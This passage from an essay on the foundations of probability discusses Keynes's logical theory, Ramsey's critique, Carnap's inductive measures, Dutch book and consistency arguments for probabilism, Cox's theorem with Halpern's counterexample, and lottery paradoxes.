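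Keynes also derives the laws of probability for these relations, at least where they can be added and multiplied. Ramsey (1922) found a gap in the derivation in his review, *Mr Keynes on Probability*. Keynes defines the sum of the probabilities of "a and b" and "a and not b" as the probability of a. That definition works only if equal parts always have equal sums, a substantial assumption that should be stated as an axiom. The gap is easy to fill, and the physicist Richard Cox later derived the laws by another route. As Broad remarks, someone who rejects Keynes's account of what probability is could accept much of this formal part of the book.

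### Probabilities without numbers

The laws of probability, as usually stated, are about numbers. Keynes thinks that only a special class of probabilities have them.

Keynes first considers underwriters, who will name a price for insuring against almost anything. On 23 August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent for a policy that paid in full if Woodrow Wilson became president, 30 per cent for one on Taft and 20 per cent for one on Roosevelt. These add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three could count on a profit of 10 per cent. Heavy demand for one policy would have pushed up its price even if the evidence about the election had not changed. When the steamship *Waratah* disappeared off South Africa, the reinsurance rate rose as time passed, fell when ships set out to look for her, and rose again when somebody found unidentified wreckage. Keynes thinks figures such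 as 75, 83 and 78 per cent were at most partly reasoned.

De Finetti could answer that an underwriter hasn't named a fair price, because she only sells. Keynes would still object that making someone name a number shows only that she can name one, not that her evidence determines it.

An English court had faced the same problem in 1911. A newspaper received 6,000 photographs for a beauty competition, and its readers voted to narrow the field to about fifty women, from whom a judge was to choose twelve. One of the fifty missed her interview through the organiser's fault and sued for the loss of her chance. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams put the average chance at about one in four, but the court could reach a figure only by leaving out part of what it knew. Keynes points out that the plaintiff had come top of her district, so her chance was better than average by an amount nobody could state,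 and that it also depended on the judge's taste in faces.

Keynes argues that some probabilities can't even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. It is then rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella, and to waste no time debating it. He makes the same point about three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. He sees no reason why any one of these generalisations must be more probable than another, or equally probable.

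Keynes compares degrees of probability to degrees of similarity, which cannot always be ranked. A book bound in blue morocco and one bound in red calf are each more like a book in red morocco than one in blue calf is. But nobody can say whether the difference in colour or the difference in leather makes a book less like the red morocco. Keynes pictures probabilities as points on many paths, all running from impossibility to certainty. One probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty on the same path. Paths can cross, and one of them contains the numerical probabilities, but points on separate paths may have no order.

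Probabilities can be compared in two basic cases. First, a conjunction is less probable than either of its parts, unless the evidence and that part together guarantee the other. Second, a single new fact raises a probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Combining these cases allows some further comparisons. Keynes suggests that Caesar's invasion of Britain is more probable than Romulus's founding of Rome because, although both rest on tradition, the tradition about Caesar starts later and is supported by other evidence.

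If this is right, probabilism should apply only to definite credences, since someone who has no definite credence in rain does not violate the additivity rule. Ramsey's method of measurement assigns her an exact number once her preferences satisfy his axioms, but Keynes could say that the axioms already require her to have settled questions that her evidence leaves open.

### The weight of an argument

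An argument also has what Keynes calls weight, which depends on how much relevant evidence it contains. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but it always adds weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

He illustrates this with two urns. One is known to hold black and white balls in equal numbers. The mixture in the other is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument about the first urn has more weight. The first figure is no more likely to be right than the second, since each is correct given its evidence. Greater weight also does not always narrow the range of likely values. Someone who thinks that a quantity lies between 5 and 9, and probably near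 7, may learn that it is 5, 8 or 9. She then has more evidence, but the likely values are more spread out.

A betting account can capture some of the difference in weight between two bodies of evidence, even when both give a fair price of 0.5. It does so through conditional prices, which show how far each credence would move on new evidence. Suppose each urn holds just two balls, and somebody draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability of white on the next draw is still one half for the urn with the known mixture. It rises to three-quarters for the urn with the unknown mixture, because the draw has ruled out two black balls and made two white ones more likely.

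Keynes was unsure how much the weight of an argument mattered in practice. Getting more information before acting is often sensible, but at some point it stops being worth the trouble, and he found no principle for deciding when. Broad suggested a reason to prefer arguments of greater weight. He supposed that every event has a finite set of conditions that together settle whether it happens. A high probability based on little evidence is a poor guide, because the unknown conditions may make the event fail to happen. If the probability stays high when nearly all the relevant conditions are known, that suggests what the complete set would show. But this explanation assumes that every event has such conditions.

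### The principle of indifference

Probabilities can be given numerical values when the possibilities can be divided into a finite list of equally probable alternatives. Traditionally, alternatives were considered equally probable if there was no known reason to favour any of them. Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference and showed that it can go badly wrong.

If we know nothing about a book's color, we have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the principle of indifference gives red a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, it gives black and blue one half each. These three alternatives exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, yet they add up to 1.5.

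The second paradox concerns a substance whose specific volume, the space taken up by a unit of mass, lies somewhere between 1 and 3. By the rule, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so the density lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same rule it is as likely to fall below 2/3 as above. But a density above 2/3 means a specific volume below 1.5. The specific volume therefore has probability one half of lying between 1 and 2, and also one half of lying between 1 and 1.5, so the probability that it lies between 1.5 and 2 must be zero. Keynes takes the example from the German writer Johannes von Kries and adds that, with a suitable choice of scale, the rule would give equal probability to the parts of any division of the range.

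His repair has two parts. The evidence must be symmetrical, meaning that any relevant information about one alternative is matched by corresponding information about each of the others. Deciding what is relevant takes judgment. The colour of a ball is normally irrelevant to whether somebody draws it, but it becomes relevant if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person is using a magnet.

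The alternatives must also be indivisible. The principle doesn't apply if either of two alternatives splits into two possible, incompatible alternatives of the same form. "The book is not red" covers "the book is black" and "the book is blue", and as Broad says, non-red isn't a colour. Someone ignorant of geography can't treat a stranger as equally likely to live in France, Great Britain, Ireland or the British Isles, because the British Isles include Great Britain and Ireland. Specific volume has no indivisible alternatives, because any range contains smaller ranges.

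The restrictions remove the contradictions about books and countries, mostly by leaving those cases without numerical probabilities, and the principle still applies to dice, coins and cards. "The book is red" is divisible, since a red book may be scarlet or crimson, so the principle assigns no number to the probability that an unseen book is red. Keynes could accept this because he had already argued that most probabilities are not numerical.

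Specific volume is a harder case for Keynes. He wanted to allow the principle of indifference for a point on a line, provided the line is first divided into equal segments and the principle is applied to which segment contains the point. Ramsey replied that the same device works for density. If we divide the ranges of density and specific volume each into equal intervals and apply the principle to both, the contradiction returns in a form that satisfies Keynes's conditions. Keynes had in fact written that the device was unavailable here, because specific volume has no definite units by which to define equal ranges. That remark saves him from contradiction, but only by adding to his formal condition a judgment about which scales divide a quantity into truly equal parts.

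In 1922, Ramsey proposed a stricter version of the principle of indifference. It holds when the subject must have one of a finite number of fully specific properties of a given kind and the evidence bears on each in the same way. He thought there was no probability for a point on a line or an unknown density.

### Ramsey's objections

Ramsey had attended Keynes's economics lectures and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, discussed the *Treatise* with him. Ramsey's review challenged the book's axiom that a probability relation holds between any two propositions that are not self-contradictory. He asks how probable it is that his carpet is blue, given only that Napoleon was a great general. Answering one half leads to contradictions, and Keynes would say that the probability has no numerical value. Ramsey thinks it more natural to say that there is no probability,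 since the two propositions are unrelated. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, replies that Keynes elsewhere allows for probabilities that don't exist and for evidence that is irrelevant. At worst, then, the axiom is too broad, and a theory with fewer probability relations would still be a logical theory.

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey had come to doubt that any of Keynes's probability relations exist. Keynes said that people at least sometimes perceive these relations. Ramsey wrote, "I do not perceive them", and said he would need an argument to believe in them. He suspected that other people didn't perceive them either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, calls this a psychological argument and also remarks that hardly anyone still defends a view like Keynes's.

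Failing to see a probability relation is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Keynes had already said that people differ in logical intuition and that some probability relations may be beyond everyone. Deduction also depends on insight, since, as Broad notes, judging whether an argument is valid ultimately requires seeing that one thing follows from another. But people who disagree about a long proof can break it into small steps until they find the one they disagree on, and usually one of them then concedes. No comparable method settles a dispute over whether some evidence supports a conclusion to degree 0.6 or 0.7.

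Keynes's view is easier to defend if insight only has to show whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion. Almost everyone would agree that the emetic makes the man's death less likely. But they agree because they know what emetics do, and that knowledge belongs among the premises. Logic alone doesn't connect emetics with survival. We can test whether anyone perceives the logical relation itself only by removing that background knowledge.

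Ramsey also objected that if we could perceive probability relations, they ought to be easiest to see between very simple propositions, such as "This is red" and "That is blue". Yet nobody claims to know what probability one of these gives the other. People do agree that a tossed coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, but the evidence there is so complicated that nobody could list it. Ramsey compared this to everybody knowing the laws of geometry but nobody being able to tell whether a given object was round or square. If someone asked him about the red and blue things, he would imagine that one proposition was all he knew and guess how confident he would then be of the other, which would mean consulting his own dispositions rather than inspecting a relation between the propositions.

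Replying that the two propositions are irrelevant to each other doesn't settle the probability of "That is blue". They may be irrelevant, but that only means that learning "This is red" leaves the probability unchanged, and Keynes still has to say what it was. He can explain the coin better, because symmetry between heads and tails doesn't require a full list of the evidence, as long as whatever bears on one side has a match on the other. A short sentence about colour may be easy to read but have no such symmetry. This difference explains the pattern of agreement fairly well, but accepting it means conceding that the relations people reliably recognise are mostly those in games of chance, where Ramsey could explain the agreement without them.

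His remaining charge is that Keynes holds two conflicting views. Most of the *Treatise* treats probability as independent of minds, but in one passage Keynes says that it is in a sense relative to "the principles of human reason" and doesn't presume perfect logical insight. He fears that otherwise "we are altogether adrift in the unknown", because nobody could ever tell what degree of belief would be justified by a logical relation we can't comprehend.

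Ramsey compares Keynes to a surveyor who worries that his estimates of mountains' heights may be wrong, and so declares that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. When the surveyor reaches a mountain hidden in mist, he gives it a non-numerical height because he can't see whether it is taller than the others. Ramsey also finds a regress in Keynes's view. If people may speak only of the probability they have reason to suppose holds, because their insight might be faulty, then their insight into what they have reason to suppose might be faulty too.

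A defender can remove the inconsistency by separating the relation from the credence. The relation between h and a doesn't depend on who knows about it. Whether a particular person's credence is rational does vary with human powers, because she has to know a secondary proposition to justify it. Much of what Keynes says about secondary propositions fits this reading, though the troublesome passage is about probability itself. The repair also leaves a person who can't see the relation without guidance, since the theory doesn't specify what credence she should have in the meantime.

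The surveyor comparison works less well against non-numerical probabilities because it assumes that the mountain behind the mist has a definite height. Keynes meant his cases of the umbrella and the three sets of experiments to show that a probability may have no definite numerical value, and he points out that nobody has proposed even an impractical method for calculating one.

### How much Keynes gave up

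Keynes replied in 1931, after Ramsey's death, in a review of Ramsey's collected papers. He accepted that Ramsey had shown the calculus of probabilities to be rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent with one another. He now said that the basis of those degrees of belief was part of our human makeup, perhaps the result of natural selection, and closer to perception and memory than to formal logic. "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right," he wrote. But he thought that Ramsey had not yet managed to separate rational belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit, as Ramsey did, did not fully explain it.

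Scholars have argued for decades over how much Keynes conceded in this passage, and Gerrard surveys their positions. Richard Braithwaite, a friend of both Keynes and Ramsey, thought Keynes had agreed that probability is about degrees of belief, and might have accepted some form of measurement by betting. Bradley Bateman holds that Keynes switched to a subjective theory, then changed his mind again around 1938, when he came to allow a frequency theory for physical phenomena. Anna Carabelli dismisses the passage as lip service. Rod O'Donnell reads it as granting only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms, which Keynes did not accept. Jochen Runde and John Davis take a middle position, that Keynes gave up the logical relations but kept his view that many probabilities have no number. Gerrard thinks the dispute has been too narrow, and that Ramsey's main effect on Keynes was to move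 him towards pragmatism and an interest in vague knowledge.

O'Donnell's reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence about natural selection, because someone who merely grants that a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't need to say where human degrees of belief come from. Still, Keynes's reservation shows that he wanted more from rational belief than consistency.

### Carnap's measures

Ramsey had noticed in 1926 that a logical theory of probability could do without an indefinable relation. It could use a relation that anybody can check, such as the one between premises that report a thousand instances of a generalisation and a conclusion that reports one more. That relation might justify a certain degree of belief. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born logician, worked out a theory of this kind in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He fixed a simple artificial language, gave a weight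 to every world it could describe, and defined the support that evidence gives a conclusion as the probability of the conclusion conditional on the evidence, calculated from those weights.

The probabilities then depend on the weights. Suppose the language has names for three balls and one predicate, "white". A state description specifies whether each ball is white, so there are eight state descriptions. A structure specifies only how many balls are white, so there are four structures. One measure gives every state description the same weight. The other gives every structure the same weight and divides it equally among the state descriptions that belong to it.

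| White balls | State descriptions | Weight of each if all state descriptions are equal | Weight of each if all structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two balls are white. Two state descriptions remain possible, one in which the third ball is white and one in which it isn't. If all state descriptions have equal weight, the probability that the third is white is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8), or one half. It was one half before anyone looked at a ball, and with a thousand balls it would still be one half after 999 white ones. If all structures have equal weight, the probability is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or three-quarters. It starts at one half and rises to two-thirds after one white ball, then to three-quarters after two. Carnap favoured this second measure because it allows learning from experience.

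Keynes had taken the opposite view. He discusses two cards from different packs lying face down on a table. Someone turns one over and it is black. If the possible numbers of black cards are equally probable at the start, the other card is black with probability two-thirds. If the possible arrangements are equally probable, the answer is one half. Keynes thinks only the second assumption is legitimate, because the evidence about the numbers isn't symmetrical. Among four balls, for example, there are six ways for two to be black and only four ways for one to be, so anyone who treats the two proportions as equally probable ignores a relevant difference.

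This argument is good by the standard of Keynes's own principle, but it leads to the measure that rules out learning from experience. He therefore had to find another basis for induction, and chose the hypothesis that all the properties of things arise from a finite number of basic ones. Ramsey objected that, if "property" is taken in its widest sense, this hypothesis only means that there are finitely many things, since n things form only 2ⁿ classes.

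### Is the choice of measure logical?

Both of Carnap's measures satisfy the laws of probability, and both are symmetric across the three balls. No truth table or rule of inference gives a reason to choose one over the other. Anyone who prefers equal weights for structures because they allow learning is assuming that the past is some guide to the future, and a logic of induction was supposed to justify that assumption.

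Carnap later described a whole family of measures that differ only in the value of one number, λ. With one predicate, if s of n balls so far have been white, the probability that the next is white is (s + λ/2) / (n + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives the equal-structure measure. After two draws, both white, a λ of 10 gives 7/12, or about 0.58, and as λ grows the probability approaches one half. A larger λ therefore means slower learning from evidence, and it is hard to see what in logic could determine its value.

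Even the equal-structure measure, which allows learning from experience, gives low probabilities to generalisations about populations much larger than the sample. If there are N balls and the first n have been white, the probability that all N are white is (n + 1) / (N + 1). After a hundred white balls out of a million, that is about one in ten thousand. For any fixed n, it goes to zero as N grows without limit. Carnap could answer that people rarely need the generalisation, because they act on predictions about the next instance or the next few, which have high probabilities. That answer is less satisfactory for a physicist, who may care whether the law itself is true.

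The probability also depends on the language used to describe the balls. If we replace "white or not white" with three colours, white, black and red, there are ten structures. Giving each equal weight makes the probability that the third ball is white after two white ones 3/5, compared with 3/4 in the simpler language, even though the balls and the observations are the same. This is the paradox of the unseen book again, but here it arises from the choice of vocabulary rather than the list of alternatives.

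Nelson Goodman used invented predicates to raise a worse version of the problem. We can call a ball "chalky" if it is one of the first two and white, or if it is the third and not white. If the first two balls are white, they are also chalky. In a language whose only predicate is "chalky", the equal-structure measure then gives a probability of three-quarters that the third ball is chalky too, and therefore only one quarter that it is white.

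Keynes could have answered that the meaning of the terms is part of the evidence, as he insists elsewhere. "Chalky" means one thing for the third ball and another for the rest, so the evidence isn't symmetrical between "chalky" and "white". Goodman's reply was that this depends on which word one starts with. For someone who grew up with "chalky", "white" is the word that needs a special clause for the third ball. A defender of Keynes can insist that whiteness is a real resemblance between things and chalkiness isn't. That is very plausible, but it is a claim about the world or about good classification, and a rule based only on the form of sentences can't supply it.

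Other defenders make weaker claims. Some compare choosing a measure to choosing axioms, which logicians also assess partly by their results without concluding that deduction is a matter of taste. Others give up exact degrees and claim only that logic determines whether evidence raises or lowers a probability. Every measure in Carnap's family with a finite λ above zero makes a third white ball more probable after two white ones, so perhaps logic settles that much. But these defenders still need a reason to exclude the measure that gives every state description the same weight, which Keynes thought was the correct one.

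## Probability laws as rules of consistency for partial belief

Both of Carnap's measures obey the laws of probability, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. Ramsey had already proposed a smaller role for logic. In *Truth and Probability* he called the laws "an extension to partial beliefs of formal logic, the logic of consistency". Formal logic only rules out certain combinations of beliefs, and on Ramsey's view the laws of probability do the same for credences.

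Because credences are not true or false, anyone who agrees with Ramsey has to explain what makes incoherent credences inconsistent. Brian Skyrms, David Christensen and Colin Howson give different explanations, but they agree that the sure loss in a Dutch book only reveals the inconsistency. It therefore doesn't matter that no bookmaker is likely to know a person's credences or be able to make her bet.

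### One payoff with two values

Ramsey's first complaint about incoherent credences was that a person who had them would choose differently depending on the wording of the options. Skyrms made this the core of his account. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen 1996) quotes Skyrms's 1980 description of the probability laws as "conditions for the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Armendt reads the Dutch book argument the same way. For both philosophers, a consistent person gives the same arrangement the same value when it is described in different words.

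The coding agent with credences of 0.6 in Pass, 0.2 in Fail and 0.7 in "Pass or Fail" assigns two different values to the same payoff. It values one ticket on "Pass or Fail" at 0.7, but a pair of tickets, one on Pass and one on Fail, at 0.8.

*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives the law for conditional credences in the same style, by requiring a conditional bet to cost the same as a pair of ordinary tickets with the same payoffs.

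To get the addition law, Skyrms has to assume that equal payoffs deserve equal values, that an agent's credence in a proposition is the value it puts on a ticket for that proposition, and that the value of a pair of tickets is the sum of their separate values. Without the last assumption, an agent could value the single ticket on a disjunction and the pair of tickets on its disjuncts at 0.7 each, while valuing the two tickets in the pair separately at 0.6 and 0.2. It would give equal payoffs equal values, but its credences would break the addition law.

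De Finetti made the same assumption about sums and called it rigidity with respect to risk. He admitted that it is strictly false, because people dislike risk. Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti thought it close enough to the truth for small amounts of money, since the proofs of the basic laws never combine more than three bets.

Christensen objects to identifying credences with values. If incoherent credences are faulty because of the agent's preferences, those preferences must be part of the credences. De Finetti accepted this definition of credence, because he thought talk of probability would otherwise stay at "the level of verbal diarrhoea". Most philosophers no longer define things by the procedures for measuring them. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their typical causes and effects, can still hold that being confident of rain partly consists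 in being willing to pay well for a ticket on it. But being confident of "rain or snow" is just as plausibly part of being confident of rain. Anyone who thinks the laws of probability are worth stating as a norm must admit that people who are confident of rain sometimes lack this further confidence. Christensen sees no reason to deny that they could also lack the willingness to pay.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, adds that credences do much more than guide choices. For example, an athlete plays badly because she has little confidence that she will succeed. A man grows more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. Patients improve because they are confident that their medicine works.

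He uses such cases against the argument for probabilism that derives from Ramsey's method of measuring belief. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent her as maximizing expected value with exactly one coherent set of credences. Defenders of the argument conclude that these are her actual credences. But an incoherent set might better explain her fears and inferences. Lyle Zynda had also shown that an incoherent set can fit the same preferences equally well if we combine it with her values by a non-standard rule.

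A more cautious follower of Skyrms could claim only that credences cause the matching values in ideal circumstances. Christensen replies with the case of a being that has beliefs but no preferences. If it is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", something is surely wrong with its beliefs. It would be strange to locate the fault in preferences it might have acquired but didn't.

### Prices that a credence sanctions

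Christensen keeps the bets but changes how they relate to belief. On his view, a credence of two-thirds in a proposition sanctions a price of two-thirds for a ticket on it as fair, meaning that the credence justifies judging the price fair. A person with that credence may refuse the bet because she dislikes risk or can't afford to lose, but other things being equal, she ought to judge the price fair.

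Christensen then adds two premises. A set of prices is defective if someone can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use it to inflict a sure loss. A single set of credences is defective if it sanctions all the prices in a defective set. The coding agent's credences sanction prices of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, which guarantee a bettor 0.1, so the credences are defective. Christensen doesn't reduce this defect to inconsistency among full beliefs or preferences. He offers the laws of probability as the best candidate for a formal rule that does for credences what consistency does for full beliefs, and he claims intuitive support for them rather than proof.

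His argument still depends on the assumption that bets that are fair separately must be fair together. Someone who denies this can say that each of the agent's prices is faultless and only the combination is bad. The premise about defective sets of prices rules out this reply without giving an independent reason against it.

Christensen also considers whether the argument is circular. We may match a credence of 0.6 with a price of 0.6 only because we are used to calculating expected values, which already assumes the laws of probability. He answers that a person who had never heard of those laws could still see the match.

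For incoherent credences, however, the match between credence and fair price is less obvious. Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. If she pays q for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, she gains 1 − q or loses q. Weighing these by her two credences, she breaks even when 0.6 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × q, which gives a price of about 0.545. The same calculation for no rain gives about 0.455. These prices sum to 1, so nobody can exploit them. If she instead weighs only what the ticket pays out, she gets 0.6, as Christensen supposes. Her fair price depends on how she describes the bet to herself, which is the fault Skyrms had in mind.

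Skyrms and Christensen also disagree about changes of credence. The agent in the earlier example prices Pass at 0.75 given unaltered tests but plans to move to 0.9 if it learns that the tests are unaltered. Skyrms holds that this plan amounts to a current price for the conditional bet, so the agent has two prices for one bet. Christensen describes a man who would feel sure of a friend's success if he heard that the friend was trying to give up smoking, but who wouldn't bet on it today, even on condition that the friend tries. This man is disposed to change his credence but doesn't have the matching price for the conditional bet.

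Armendt avoids the example by requiring a commitment to the plan. Christensen answers with a case from Patrick Maher, in which a superior being offers someone eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. The person may commit to taking a drug that produces the belief, but will not bet now that pigs can fly, even on condition that the drug works. Christensen adds that deductive logic contains no rules for changing one's mind. Logic therefore supplies no notion of consistency to extend to updating, as it does for credences held at one time.

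### Howson's comparison with truth values

Howson takes the comparison with logic more literally. In propositional logic, an assignment of truth values is consistent if it can be extended to every compound sentence while following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If someone marks "rain" true, "wind" true and "rain and wind" false, no such extension exists, so the assignment is inconsistent.

*Logic with numbers* (Howson 2007) defines consistency for credences in a formally similar way. The forecaster who gave 0.7 to rain, 0.7 to wind and 0.3 to both cannot extend those credences to all the compounds without breaking the laws of probability, since "rain or wind" would need a credence of 1.1. Logical consequence also has a counterpart. If she had stated only the two credences of 0.7, her credence in "rain and wind" would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, because it does so in every extension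 that obeys the laws. *Can logic be combined with probability?* (Howson 2009) traces this approach to the 1960s, when Haim Gaifman, and then Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, adapted logicians' methods for defining consistency and consequence.

On this account, consistency concerns whether an assignment has an extension, so it doesn't matter that credences can't be true together. But Howson still has to explain why the laws of probability should play the same role for credences that the rules for truth values play in logic. He takes a person's credence to be the betting price she considers fair, whether or not she wants to bet. The addition law follows if bets that are fair separately are also fair together and each proposition has only one fair price. A fair bet on Pass and a fair bet on Fail then make a fair bet on "Pass or Fail", at the sum of their prices. In a paper with Allan Franklin, Howson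 concluded that the axioms of probability are simply deductive logic applied to claims about fair odds. Christensen objects that a credence differs from a claim about odds, and that a person can have one without the other.

The comparison is also weak in that the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" determine the rules for truth values but not the addition law. Someone could replace that law with the rule that "A or B" always gets the larger of the two credences, and call an assignment consistent if it has an extension that follows this rule. This definition would resemble the one in logic just as closely. Only the assumption about fair bets favours the addition law, so Howson's argument is no stronger than that assumption.

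### Cox's derivation without bets

In 1946, Cox derived the laws of probability without mentioning bets. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states his basic premises. The credibility of a proposition A on evidence E is a real number, c(A | E). There are also two functions, S and F, such that

c(not A | E) = S(c(A | E)),

c(A and B | E) = F(c(B | A and E), c(A | E)).

According to the second equation, the credibility that some code will compile and pass its tests depends only on the credibility that it will compile and the credibility that it will pass if it compiles. Cox also assumed that both functions are twice differentiable.

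For Cox, consistency requires different routes to the same conclusion to give the same number. We can build up "A and B and C" by joining C to "A and B", or by joining "B and C" to A. Let z be the credibility of A, y that of B given A, and x that of C given both. If the two routes agree,

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A function that satisfies this equation for all numbers is called associative. Cox showed that an associative and sufficiently smooth F is multiplication on some other scale. Since "not not A" is equivalent to A, similar reasoning about S shows that on a suitable scale the credibilities of A and "not A" sum to 1.

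The addition law follows, because on that scale c(A or B) is 1 − c(not A and not B), which equals 1 − c(not A) × (1 − c(B | not A)). Multiplying this out gives c(A) + c(not A and B). If A and B exclude each other, "not A and B" is equivalent to B, so the sum is c(A) + c(B).

Cox concludes that some continuous, one-to-one rescaling turns the credibilities into probabilities, not that they already are probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still presents the theorem as proof that the laws of probability are the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, "up to a constant exponent". That exponent allows a person's credences to be the squares of probabilities, such as 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain. Their square roots are 0.6 and 0.4, so they satisfy Cox's conclusion. But if this person sells bets at these prices, each paying 1 if it wins, a bettor can buy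 both for 0.52 and be certain to collect 1. Cox's theorem therefore doesn't establish probabilism without some further reason to prefer one scale.

The premises stated so far also leave a gap in the proof. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had described a system in which F picks the smaller of its two inputs and no rescaling yields probabilities. Cox's smoothness condition excludes that system, but Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed another that meets the condition. He noticed that the argument from two routes shows F to be associative only for numbers that are the credibilities of suitable propositions. With finitely many worlds there are finitely many such numbers, and F need not be associative for the rest.

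His example has twelve worlds in four groups of three. Credibilities come from weights on the worlds, with one exception. When the evidence leaves open all three worlds of the last group, he moves a tiny weight δ from the first of them to the second. The credibilities within each group then determine four values of F:

| Weights in the group | First world, given the first two | First two worlds, given all three | First world, given all three |
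|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to turn the two middle figures into the last one. We can apply F to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Starting with the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19), which is (3 − δ)/19. Starting with the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19. If some rescaling turned F into multiplication, the results would be equal, because grouping doesn't affect a product. So no such rescaling exists, even though F can be arbitrarily smooth and S is 1 − x.

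These credibilities even obey the addition law. But the credibility of the first world in the last group, given the first two worlds in that group, is 3/5, while the ratio of the unconditional credibilities is (3 − δ)/5. A bettor could exploit the difference with a conditional bet. The betting test therefore rules out credibilities that Cox's premises, in this form, allow.

Halpern examines several ways to repair the theorem. Jeff Paris assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some nested propositions have conditional credibilities as close to those numbers as we like. This makes F associative, but it requires infinitely many worlds. Cox assumed in 1946 that F is associative for all numbers, which Paul Snow pointed out after Halpern's first paper overlooked it. Cox's version covers finite cases, but it needs a further equation for S that Halpern finds hard to regard as natural.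 It also restricts how people would combine credibilities that they never have.

We can also supply the missing numbers by adding propositions about irrelevant coin tosses to a finite case, or by requiring the same F and S for every subject matter and so drawing on a large family of finite cases. Halpern thought the requirement of a common F and S perhaps the most reasonable, but he knew of no version that allows belief to have only finitely many degrees. Keynes would have objected to an earlier premise, that credibility is a real number, because it makes the credibility of rain comparable with that of every other proposition, even when the barometer is high and the clouds are black. Halpern agrees that this is a strong assumption, but he doesn't propose abandoning probability, which he thinks has other justifications.

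### A thousand lottery tickets

If the laws of probability extend logic, they should agree with it when full belief is certainty, and for finitely many propositions they do. Suppose the propositions in a finite list cannot all be true, so that at least one is false in every world. Call the difference between 1 and a credence its shortfall. If the credences are coherent, the shortfalls add up to the expected number of false propositions, which is at least 1. A person with coherent credences therefore can't be certain of every proposition in an inconsistent list, though she can be nearly certain of each if the list is long.

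In a 1,000-ticket version of Kyburg's lottery, a person can coherently have credence 0.999 that each ticket will lose and credence 1 that some ticket will win. Each of the thousand credences of 0.999 falls short of certainty by 0.001, and these shortfalls add up to exactly 1.

If she believes whatever has a credence of at least 0.99, she has 1,001 beliefs that can't all be true. She believes that the first ten tickets will all lose, since her credence in that is 0.99, but not that the first eleven will, since her credence in that is 0.989. Her rule guarantees that any 99 of her beliefs are consistent, because the amounts by which their credences fall short of 1 add up to at most 0.99. It doesn't guarantee this for 100 or more. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same problem in a larger lottery.

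Kyburg accepted the separate beliefs and denied that a rational person must believe their conjunction. Others deny that she should believe her ticket will lose, or reject the rule linking belief to a threshold. None of these responses changes her credences, and Skyrms, Christensen and Howson would find nothing wrong with those credences.

### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

With infinitely many tickets, credences can obey the three laws and still assign certainty to claims that cannot all be true. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each whole number, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all are equally likely to win. The credence that any given ticket wins must be 0, because any positive credence, however small, would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. The credence that any given ticket loses is therefore 1, but so is the credence that some ticket wins.

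The three laws allow this, since the addition law covers only finite sums. Countable additivity extends it to infinite lists. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on exclude one another, the credence that one of them is true must be c(A₁) + c(A₂) + c(A₃) + …. In the fair lottery that sum is 0, so countable additivity forbids the credences. A bettor can also exploit them by getting a bet on each ticket from the agent for nothing. The agent has to pay 1 on the winner, so it loses 1 in every world.

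De Finetti himself described this bettor but denied that the credences were incoherent. He defined coherence by finite sets of bets, and no finite set guarantees a loss here, because a ticket that the bettor hasn't covered may win. He had already treated the claim that fair bets add up to a fair bet as an approximation that holds for a few small bets. He thought that applying it to infinitely many bets begs the question. He also found it strange that a formal axiom should force people to favour some tickets. Countable additivity permits credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but these give the first ten tickets about 99.9 per cent of the total. Every other permitted assignment also concentrates nearly all the credence on finitely many tickets.

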